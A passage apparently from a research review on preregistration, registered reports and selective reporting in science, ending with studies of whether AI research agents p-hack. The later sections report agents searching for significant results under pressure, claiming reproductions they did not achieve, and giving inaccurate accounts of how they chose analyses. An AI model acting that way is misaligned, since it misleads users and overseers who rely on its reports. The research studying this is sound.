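This changes what she gains by searching. Suppose an ordinary journal accepts 80% of the articles that report a significant result and 20% of those that do not. If naps do nothing and she follows her plan, she has a 5% chance of a significant result and so a 23% chance of acceptance. If she uses all four of the freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated, her chance of a significant result rises to 61% and her chance of acceptance to 56%. With in-principle acceptance, her chance of acceptance no longer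 depends on the p-value, and she could lose the guarantee if she departs from the plan.

Preregistration alone leaves most of a researcher's incentive to get positive results in place, because she still has to find a journal that will publish them. To help authors resist this pressure, the Center for Open Science offers a model reply to reviewers or editors who want a preregistered analysis deleted because it found nothing. Preregistration does help honest researchers defend themselves. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't accuse a researcher of p-hacking for using an unusual analysis that was in the plan. But preregistration doesn't make a null result any easier to publish.

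In-principle acceptance removes only the pressure from journals. A surprising result may still bring a researcher press coverage or a grant, and a company testing its own product may not care about publication.

| | GLP protocol | Trial registration | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan | Study director and, under US rules, the sponsor | Registry staff review the entry; approval of the trial itself is separate | The authors | Journal editor and peer reviewers |
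| Is the plan public? | No | Yes, with some deferrals in the UK | OSF: yes, after up to four years. AsPredicted: only if an author publishes it | Depends on the journal; some publish the plan first |
| Record of changes | Signed and dated amendment with a reason | Edited entry with a public history | OSF: an update with a reason. AsPredicted: no edits after publication, so authors must explain changes in the article | Authors report changes to the journal, which decides whether the guarantee still holds |
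| Who checks | The laboratory's quality assurance unit and government inspectors | Regulators look for missing information; readers can compare versions | Any reviewer or reader who chooses to | Peer reviewers, in the second stage |
| Cost of a breach | FDA can disqualify the laboratory and refuse its studies | Fines for missing information; rejection by medical journals | Damage to the authors' reputation, if someone notices | Loss of guaranteed publication |

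Of these four, only the registered report lets outsiders refuse the plan and requires the same outsiders to compare the results with it later. It is also slow, because every study has to wait for reviewers before it can start.

### Adoption in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have barely used these forms. In a 2021 column for *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen looked at the submission guidelines of the twenty highest-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. He also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, a general journal that accepts them, and found none about AI.

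Gundersen considered several excuses for this and rejected them. One was that AI research is mostly theoretical, but his earlier survey had found that 81% of the work at top AI conferences was experimental. Another was that the field is already rigorous, but he cited failed attempts to reproduce results on recommender systems and reinforcement learning.

Gundersen took the practical obstacles more seriously. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no room for a second stage of review. A conference with several rounds could review the plan in one and the results in a later one, but would then have to decide what to do with authors who did not finish in time. Researchers racing to publish a new idea also have little reason to wait for reviewers. Gundersen concluded that AI journals should accept registered reports for confirmatory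 experiments, but did not argue that conferences should.

If an AI agent can run the experiments in a day, authors are less likely to miss the second deadline. Reviewing the plan would then take up most of the time, and a field whose agents produce many plans would need many more reviewers.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, where researchers submitted proposals for review before they had results. The website of the *NeurIPS 2021 pre-registration workshop* described it as a test of whether preregistration could help fix the field's peer review. The workshops did not change the rules of the main conferences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call them small initiatives with few submissions and note that AI venues still did not require preregistration.

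A paper written for a workshop on AI governance proposes that venues require preregistration. It argues that policymakers can't tell reliable AI findings from unreliable ones, and that the problem is growing with the literature. Annual publications in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, from about 476,000 to 819,000. Preregistration would show reviewers which claims researchers had predicted and which they had thought of after seeing the results. The paper admits that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, and that a mandate would need the agreement of venues and reviewers.

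Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams base their case mainly on failed replications in economics, cancer biology and psychology. These failures are good evidence that unreliable findings can do harm, but they do not show that a mandate would work in machine learning. Without review, authors could also meet a mandate with a vague plan that nobody reads, as they can with any unreviewed preregistration.

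A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, considers a system closer to registered reports for AI safety research. Researchers would submit their protocols to a registry, ideally one linked to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the result. Other researchers could then avoid repeating failed experiments. The post also suggests that automated researchers could learn from thousands of small negative results, far more than a person could read.

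The post's author nevertheless decided that the database was probably not a good idea. Others learn very little from a failed experiment unless they trust that the researchers ran it competently, so the entries would need reviewers, and the people best able to review them might have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private and would never appear in it. Researchers might also find something dangerous after promising to publish, and if they then stayed silent, the registered plan could hint at what they had found. The author preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results. AI research agents could make the writing nearly effortless, but the database would still need competent reviewers, who would have more entries to check.

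## Have such plans reduced selective reporting by human researchers?

Researchers who search for favourable results should find fewer of them once they have to follow a plan. Several teams have tested this by comparing how often studies with and without a prior plan supported their hypotheses. These comparisons are observational, since researchers, journals or the law decided which studies had a plan, and the two groups may also differ in other ways. Other teams have checked published articles against the plans their authors registered.

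### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known comparison uses trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which funds much of the US government's research on heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements. They compared results on each trial's primary outcome, the measurement that is supposed to decide whether the treatment worked. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

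The other measurements in the later trials give some reason to credit registration. Twelve of the 25 trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in almost half of these trials, not far from the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier articles never said which outcome was primary.

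More frequent comparison with established drugs does not explain the decline, Kaplan and Irvin found, because about 60% of the trials in each period compared the treatment with a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Journals had also tightened their reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin therefore say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

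The kind of outcome measured also changed, but this does not seem to explain the drop. Many early trials measured blood pressure or artery width, while most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to reduce. Among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that counted such events, about half found a benefit before 2000, and only one in about twenty did afterwards.

The timing of registration is a more serious problem. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before then, so their researchers must have registered them after the work was under way. Kaplan and Irvin checked only that registration came before publication, not that it came before anyone had seen the data.

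A low success rate is also not unusual for very large trials. In the 2024 review *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Other medical comparisons have mixed results. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite one that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials. Two others they cite, on orthodontic treatments and on trials in Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence), found larger effects in unregistered trials.

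### Positive results in psychology

In psychology, the largest gap in positive results is between registered reports and standard articles. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen standard articles. The results supported 96% of the hypotheses in the standard articles and 44% of those in the registered reports.

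A rate of 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of the results would be positive. With the same chance of detection, a rate of 44% would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is more believable. (Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, so both figures are somewhat generous.)

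The gap reflects more than the effect of the plan. Guaranteed publication also means that null results appear that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Researchers may also choose the format to test riskier hypotheses or to repeat findings they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues conclude only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap.

Fewer positive results would not be an improvement if the research became worse, and one worry was that registered reports might discourage novel work. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles in psychology and neuroscience. According to the Center for Open Science (2021), the registered reports did better on 19 criteria of rigour and quality.

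These are ratings by other researchers, and they do not show that the findings were more often true. Researchers who wrote registered reports had also chosen the format, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Brian Nosek, one of the study's authors, co-founded the Center, which promotes registered reports. Nosek and colleagues (2022) later proposed a randomised trial of the format, which would deal with self-selection.

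Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. Wiseman and Watt cite a comparison that excluded registered reports and matched 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with 193 unregistered studies on related topics. About 69% of results were positive in the preregistered group and 68% in the other. Effect sizes were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but not significantly so.

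The preregistered studies did look better designed. In 55% of them, the authors had calculated how many participants they needed to detect an effect, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Writing a plan may have made these researchers think about sample size, or careful researchers may be more likely to write plans.

The way the team counted results may have hidden a difference. They counted only tests of the registered hypotheses in preregistered studies, but every result except routine checks and openly exploratory tests in the others. Minor results that nobody had much reason to p-hack probably lowered the figure for the other studies. Even so, the comparison does not fit the summary by Vaccaro, who writes that early evidence suggests the reforms are working because preregistered studies tend to report smaller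 effects and more null results.

### A registry that reviews its plans

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, is useful for testing preregistration because most scientists think these abilities do not exist. If they are right, nearly every positive result is an error, and without selective reporting about 5% of results should be positive.

Edinburgh University's Koestler Parapsychology Unit has run a registry since 2012 that is much stricter than OSF or AsPredicted. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. They then post the plan publicly, and the researchers cannot change or withdraw it once testing begins.

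Wiseman and Watt compared the registry's studies with unregistered ones in the same journals over the same period. The results supported 16 of 100 registered hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) unregistered ones. Because one experiment often tested several hypotheses, Wiseman and Watt also counted experiments with at least one supported hypothesis. These made up 33% of registered experiments and 63% of unregistered ones.

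Watt helped found the registry, and she and Wiseman coded the studies themselves. Some of the gap probably reflects publication bias, because the registry also includes results that researchers posted without publishing an article, while the comparison group contains only published papers. The registered group is also incomplete, because researchers had not yet submitted results for eight of its 53 confirmatory studies and had abandoned another five.

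The registered rate of 16% is still well above 5%. Wiseman and Watt note that a study can follow its plan but have poor randomisation or hidden cues that reveal the answer to participants. A reviewer who concentrates on the statistics could easily miss such a cue.

| Studies with a prior plan | Positive results with a plan | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology: registered reports (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
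| Psychology: registered reports and ordinary preregistrations, first hypothesis only | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology: registered reports and ordinary preregistrations, all formal hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology: ordinary preregistrations only | 69% | 68% |
| Parapsychology: an early form of registered report, 1976–1992 | 8% | 28% |
| Parapsychology: registry with reviewed plans (Wiseman and Watt) | 16% | 47% |

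The teams counted hypotheses in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the only row without a gap is also the only one where no outsider reviewed any of the plans. Wiseman and Watt likewise conclude that registries reduce selective reporting only when they involve substantial scrutiny and openness. This is a reasonable reading of the six comparisons, though it depends heavily on one study with an awkward counting method.

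### Do researchers keep to their plans?

A plan doesn't prevent selective reporting if researchers depart from it without saying so. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if none was public, with its registry entry from before the trial began. They counted a declared change as correct.

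Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

The 87% figure may overstate the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to be counted. Thirteen of the 67 trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes favoured the treatment, but they cite an earlier review of eight studies that had looked at this. It found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials, which is hard to explain as carelessness alone.

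The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received, while *The Lancet* printed most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors disagreed with the standard their journals had endorsed. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results, and the *New England Journal* said that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

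Psychologists have done no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at the first articles to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, which had awarded the badges without reviewing the plans. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis or the sample size.

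Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the authors had not fully disclosed. These departures most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), which are two of the easiest places to p-hack.

Many departures are harmless. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and reported it. Claesen and colleagues did not examine whether the undisclosed departures helped to produce significant results. The psychologists whose work they checked were also some of the first to try preregistration. On the other hand, the team recorded no departure if a plan was vague enough to be consistent with the article.

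Researchers also leave whole hypotheses out of their articles. The philosopher Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a study in which researchers did not report every hypothesis in their plans for about half of preregistered psychology experiments. Someone who reads only the article would not know about the omitted hypotheses.

Even prominent supporters of preregistration have misreported what they preregistered. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new psychology findings replicated at a high rate when the original researchers used rigorous methods, including preregistration. The journal retracted the article in September 2024, partly because the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, although the article said they had. The authors accepted that the article was wrong about this but disputed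 the journal's other concerns. The retraction removes what had looked like some of the most direct evidence that preregistration improves replication, though it does not show that preregistration fails to do so.

### Is a time-stamp enough?

The American Economic Association's trial registry asks economists for a few basic details and lets them choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their hypotheses and tests. Researchers can therefore study whether registration alone reduces selective reporting.

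For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They treated 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of these had a pre-analysis plan.

Their main method is to look for an excess of results that only just reach significance. Each test gives a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Without selective reporting, values slightly above 1.96 should be about as common as values slightly below it. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it passes the threshold, or if journals reject results that fall short, values just above the threshold will be more common than values just below it.

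Registration alone made no detectable difference. Near the significance threshold, results from registered trials were about two percentage points less likely to be significant, a difference chance could easily produce. A second method estimated that a significant result multiplied the odds of publication by 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for the rest.

Pre-analysis plans did seem to reduce selective reporting. Among registered trials, results close to the significance threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant if the registration included a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones if there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely if there was none.

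This is the best available evidence that the content of a registration matters more than its date. However, while trials registered with a plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking than trials registered without one, they did not show significantly fewer than unregistered trials. Plans may reduce p-hacking, or researchers who register without a plan may be unusually prone to it. Brodeur and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and it covers only 83 articles.

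Many of the registrations were too late or too vague to restrain researchers. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 articles would have qualified if they had required registration before the trial began. About a third of the results in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some registrations listed outcomes as broad as "health outcomes", which would cover almost anything the researchers later chose to report. However, articles with vague registrations did not show clearly more p-hacking at the 5% threshold than those with specific ones, so the case for detailed registrations is less clear than the main result suggests.

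### Objections in principle

Some critics think that preregistration would disappoint even if everyone followed their plans. According to Maziarz's summary, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on the correct use of significance tests. Suppose a psychologist theorises that naps improve memory "under the right conditions". She registers a prediction, finds no effect, and concludes that the conditions were wrong. She has kept her false-positive rate at 5% but has learned almost nothing about her theory.

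Preregistration can be useful even when the theory being tested is weak, though it can't repair the theory. Parapsychologists have no accepted explanation of how anyone could see the future, yet reviewed plans seem to have reduced the number of positive results in their field. The psychologist's plan would also record which conditions she thought were right before she saw the data, which would make her excuse easier to recognise.

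In a related defence that Maziarz also describes, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to show that the prediction was false if it was false. Mark Rubin replies that this works only if researchers are not allowed to deviate from the plan. He also argues that readers do not need to know when a decision was made if researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways.

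Rubin's first point seems too strict. A reader who knows about a deviation can ask whether it made the test easier to pass, and can sometimes rerun the original analysis. Claesen and colleagues' results suggest that undisclosed deviations are the larger problem. Rubin's second point requires a lot from readers, who usually have only the article to go on.

Lakens also thinks it is too early to test whether preregistered studies give less biased results, because so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. That is a good reason not to conclude that preregistration can't work. But editors deciding whether their journal should require it need to know what happens when typical researchers preregister, and the existing studies measure that.

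Maziarz's own objection is that researchers can use their knowledge of the field to choose a design that is likely to give a publishable result, then preregister it and follow it exactly. He calls this "pre-hacking". It is possible because small changes in design can alter what a study finds, and researchers have a motive to do it because journals reward novel results.

A company can follow its trial plan exactly and still favour its product through the placebo that the plan specifies. Suppose it tests an antihistamine that causes a dry mouth and gives the control group a sugar pill. Those patients may notice that they have no side effects and guess that they are not getting the drug, which could make them report less relief. A placebo that also dries the mouth would remove this clue and might shrink the measured benefit.

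The problem can also arise without scheming. If twenty teams honestly register and run the same study of a treatment that does nothing, one of them should get a false positive on average. Maziarz argues that the incentives worsen the problem by pushing each team to register a slightly different design from those already published. Together, the teams then try the alternative designs and analyses that preregistration kept any single team from trying.

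Public registries partly solve this problem, because a reader who can see all twenty teams' plans will not be misled by one significant result. This doesn't work if the other nineteen teams keep their plans private. Maziarz responds that counting attempts is not enough, because differences in design can shift results by more than chance would. That is probably right, but the registered designs would at least help readers see which choices changed the result.

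Outside review addresses the sugar pill more directly, because a reviewer can object to it before the trial starts. It does less about the pressure for novelty, since reviewers of a registered report also judge whether its question is interesting. Maziarz makes a strong case against the claim that preregistration will solve the replication crisis. He does not show that preregistration fails to stop a team from choosing its analysis after seeing the data, and he accepts that an ideal plan would prevent this.

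### Which features seem to matter

The findings favour a plan detailed enough to rule out some choices, although even a careful author will leave gaps. Maziarz cites observers who followed a preregistered medical trial in the Netherlands and found that the researchers made some decisions without realising there was an alternative. Researchers can't register choices they haven't noticed, but a standard form with questions about exclusions, stopping rules and missing data would help them notice some, and an experienced reviewer would notice others.

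The evidence for outside review is suggestive but not conclusive. Registered reports combine it with guaranteed publication and a final check against the plan, and any of the three could explain why positive results are less common. The Edinburgh registry helps separate these explanations because it reviews plans but cannot promise journal publication. Its studies still had far fewer positive results than unregistered ones.

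Review on that scale is manageable for a registry that has received about a hundred plans since 2012. Wiseman and Watt accept that the volume of work would make it difficult for large psychology registries. They suggest that researchers in particular areas of psychology set up their own small registries.

Someone also has to compare the report with the plan, and the experience of medical journals shows that a public commitment to do so is not enough. Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial, partly because authors described the same outcome differently in different documents. They knew of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified. But they could only write letters, which the journals were free to ignore. A journal that made this comparison before accepting an article could refuse to publish it until the authors reported the missing outcomes.

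## Do AI research agents search for favourable results?

Experimenters can have an AI research agent repeat the same analysis two hundred times on slightly different data. This is not possible with human researchers, so studies of them mostly have to infer selective reporting from published articles. Experimenters can also give the agent data that contain no effects, so that every positive finding is an error. Four teams used these methods in 2025 and 2026 and found that agents searched for favourable results under some conditions but did so little or not at all under others.

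### Selection built into the system

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each can plan a machine-learning experiment, write and run the code, and write the paper without human help.

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three sets. A model learns from the training set, the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set, and they measure the final version on the test set. The test set is a holdout, meaning data kept from whoever is searching and used only to check what the search found. If researchers use test scores to choose a version, the winning score is no longer a fair estimate of how that version will do on new data.

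Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it would be new to the language models inside the two systems. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted only if it satisfies a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both try several experiments and use an internal reward function to decide which to pursue. Agent Laboratory gives each finished experiment a score between 0 and 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 compares the candidates as a group and picks one to develop or report. In both systems, the reward function has access to the test scores.

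To find out whether the test scores affected the choice, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects per system. The five ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A reward function that ignored the test set would have made the same choices as before.

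In 200 trials with the original scores, Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time. After the reversal, it did so 43.5% of the time. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%. In 49% of the reversed trials, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which it had never done with the original scores.

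This shows that test scores influence the selection, but not how much they inflate the results in a finished paper. The inflation depends on the number of candidates and the size of the test set. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent. On a test set of 10,000 examples, the size used here, the best score will be about half a percentage point too high on average. With 100 methods it will be about 1.2 points too high, and with five methods and only 500 examples, about 2.4 points.

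Nobody had asked either system to do well on the test set. The bias comes from the developers' decision to use test scores in the reward function, so it affects even users who ask for nothing improper. Hiding the test scores until the end would remove the bias, but a better language model might not.

### Choices that did not follow the results

In the same study, Luo and colleagues found much less selection at other stages. To check whether the systems trained on test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that hasn't trained on the test data then can't score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, because it can't predict which labels are wrong. They found no such training in 20 runs of each system.

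Six runs did beat the ceiling, three with a perfect score, but for a different reason. The systems had used only part of the supplied data or generated their own, and their papers did not always disclose this. Another Agent Laboratory run also switched to synthetic data, and the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. That looks more like a shortcut than a search for a better score, though it would mislead a reader just as badly. Under GLP, the switch would be an undocumented departure from the protocol.

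The team also offered the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to examples with many different shapes, the other to examples with many different colours. The team corrupted some of the test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system looking for the better number would report whichever was higher. Agent Laboratory's choice mostly followed the order in which its instructions listed the measures. When the shape measure was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When the colour measure was listed first, the system reported both in 17 runs and only the higher one in three. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, and otherwise mostly substituted measures of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

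The test of dataset choice gave mixed results. The team asked the systems to pick four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and baseline scores that were higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly across five difficulty levels when the baselines were hidden, with 18% from the easiest level. When the baselines were shown, that share rose to 47%. This resembles what Maziarz calls pre-hacking, because the system favoured an easy test before it had any results of its own.

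### What an auditor can see

Faults like these are hard to find in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four faults: easy datasets, training on test data, misused measures and selection by test score. Half the projects in each group had the fault. The systems rarely misused measures or trained on test data, so the team inserted some of those faults by hand.

The auditor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written instructions for detecting each fault. Given only the paper, it classified 51% of the projects correctly, about as well as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly. For selection by test score, it caught 32% of the faulty projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code. The logs help because they include the experiments that the paper leaves out.

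Even with full records, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the papers it flagged would be faulty, so a person would still have to check every flagged paper.

### When a user asks for significance

A system with no built-in preference for favourable results may still search for them when a user asks. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish the ability to reach correct conclusions from integrity, which they define as reaching the same conclusions even when someone adds irrelevant cues about the desired outcome. Most tests of integrity have used coding agents, which write and run analysis code. The two best-known coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

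In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which the two agents analysed data from four published political science studies with null or near-null results. They combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure for significance, averaging ten sessions per agent for each dataset and combination. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary requests, and that when openly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct.

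This good behaviour depended on how the team framed the request. Under a different framing, the agents searched systematically through alternative analyses and produced inflated results. The inflation was greater where the original study's design left more choices open, as one would expect if researcher degrees of freedom were the cause. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't p-hack, because the same agent may run the same search if the request is worded differently.

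Balani and Panda ran their own experiment in which the model could not search, because they gave it a fixed summary of results and asked it to report what the data showed. They collected 480 reports under four instructions, ranging from a neutral request to a demand for the strongest positive case. A second language model compared each report with the correct reading and judged only five more favourable than the data justified. When the summary described a large study that had found nothing, the demand for a positive case changed the tone of 90% of the reports but did not change the factual claim in any of them.

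Pressure still caused errors, but in unexpected directions. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 reports written under the demand for a positive case overstated how conclusive the null result was. Of the 30 reports written under an instruction to be brutally critical, 29 cast unwarranted doubt on a real effect. The task was too different from Asher and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but the small number of overly favourable reports suggests that false positives are less likely when an agent has only one set of results to describe.

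### Verdicts that moved without the estimates

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) left agents free to produce many results. The agents studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same data that 73 human teams had already analysed for that question. Claude Code and Codex each completed 20 independent runs under each of three instructions. In every run, the agent produced a research plan, code, a table of estimates and a written conclusion. Under the neutral instruction, Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Every Claude Code run produced more estimates than its plan called for.

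Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs with a neutral instruction, and in 18 runs with a confirmatory instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Its estimates changed little. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who checked only the estimates would therefore have seen almost no effect from the instruction.

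Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets in advance which results will count as support; for example, at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Without one, an agent with 50 mixed estimates can find grounds for either conclusion. Nine of the 20 plans had no rule under the neutral instruction, and 12 had none under the confirmatory one. At least ten of those 12 runs ended in support, compared with two of the nine. Claude Code openly loosened its standard in only three runs, for example by accepting a p-value of 0.10.

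Runs without a written rule became only slightly more common while supportive verdicts rose ninefold, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Having a written rule also offered little protection. At most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, so at least six came from the eight runs that had one. Under the neutral instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in a supportive verdict.

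There are two likely reasons for this. First, the number of plans with demanding rules that required a certain number of significant estimates fell from six to two, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. Second, Claude Code wrote each plan after receiving the confirmatory instruction, so the instruction could influence the rule as well as the verdict. A plan does little to constrain an agent under pressure if the same agent writes it, interprets it and can leave it out of the conclusion.

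Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from three runs to five, and its share of significantly negative estimates only from 23% to 25%. None of its neutral plans had a section with a decision rule, yet most of its verdicts were still unsupportive, so a missing rule does not by itself bias the conclusion. Under the confirmatory instruction, three of its plans had such a section. But rules that accepted a significant result on either of two measures of immigration, which are easier to satisfy, also became more common, rising from one run to five.

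The share of Codex's estimates that were significant in the opposite direction fell from 16% to 5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its analyses. However, selecting favourable results would also reduce the share of contrary ones, and with 20 runs per condition the drop may be due to chance.

Assigning the agents a belief had much less effect than telling them what to select. A third instruction described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The number of runs with supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and the average estimates hardly changed.

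Knowing the expected answer can influence an agent even when nobody has pressed it for a result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Without the published paper, both agents identified these tasks as impossible every time. When they could read the paper, Claude Code did so in 63% of attempts and Codex in 90%. When they failed, the agents tended to report the paper's figures as if they had reproduced them.

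### Significant findings in data with no effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four leading coding agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time.

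Someone who reported the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach a rate of 54%, about 41 to reach 88% and about 76 to reach 98%. The agents' tests were probably correlated, so they would need more. These are not large numbers for a coding agent, since Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run on the immigration question.

The user didn't ask for a false finding, and an agent could have replied that the data contained nothing of interest. But asking for something compelling gives the agent a reason to prefer small p-values. Gelman and Loken pointed out that selection need not be deliberate, and Gunsilius and colleagues also extend this point to agents.

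Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses between two analyses and picks the first with a probability of one minus its p-value, so a p-value of 0.01 gives it a 99% chance of being picked. If there is no effect, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time. The chance that it picks this analysis and that the p-value is below 0.05 is 0.05 − 0.05²/2, or 4.875%. The risk of a false positive when the agent reports the first analysis is therefore 4.875% divided by one half, or 9.75%. This is almost twice the intended 5%, even though the agent's choice doesn't depend on the 5% threshold.

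Some agents tried to correct for running several tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had used the data to decide which tests to count. Suppose an agent looks over 50 independent relationships in noise, formally tests the five most promising and divides the 0.05 threshold by five, to 0.01. Its chance of at least one false positive is still 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

On real data, the agents behaved inconsistently. Gunsilius and colleagues reran each agent on random subsets of the data and checked whether it chose its original analysis more often when that analysis gave a small p-value. With data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its original analysis when the p-value was small, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis every time.

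GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search when analysing data about immigration and support for welfare, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant as when it was not. In other cases, agents selected strongly while claiming that they had not. An agent's account of how it chose an analysis is therefore poor evidence that it did not select.

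### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What the agents had to do | Where selection could occur | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Carry out a machine-learning project | Choosing which experiment to pursue or report | Test scores strongly affected the choice |
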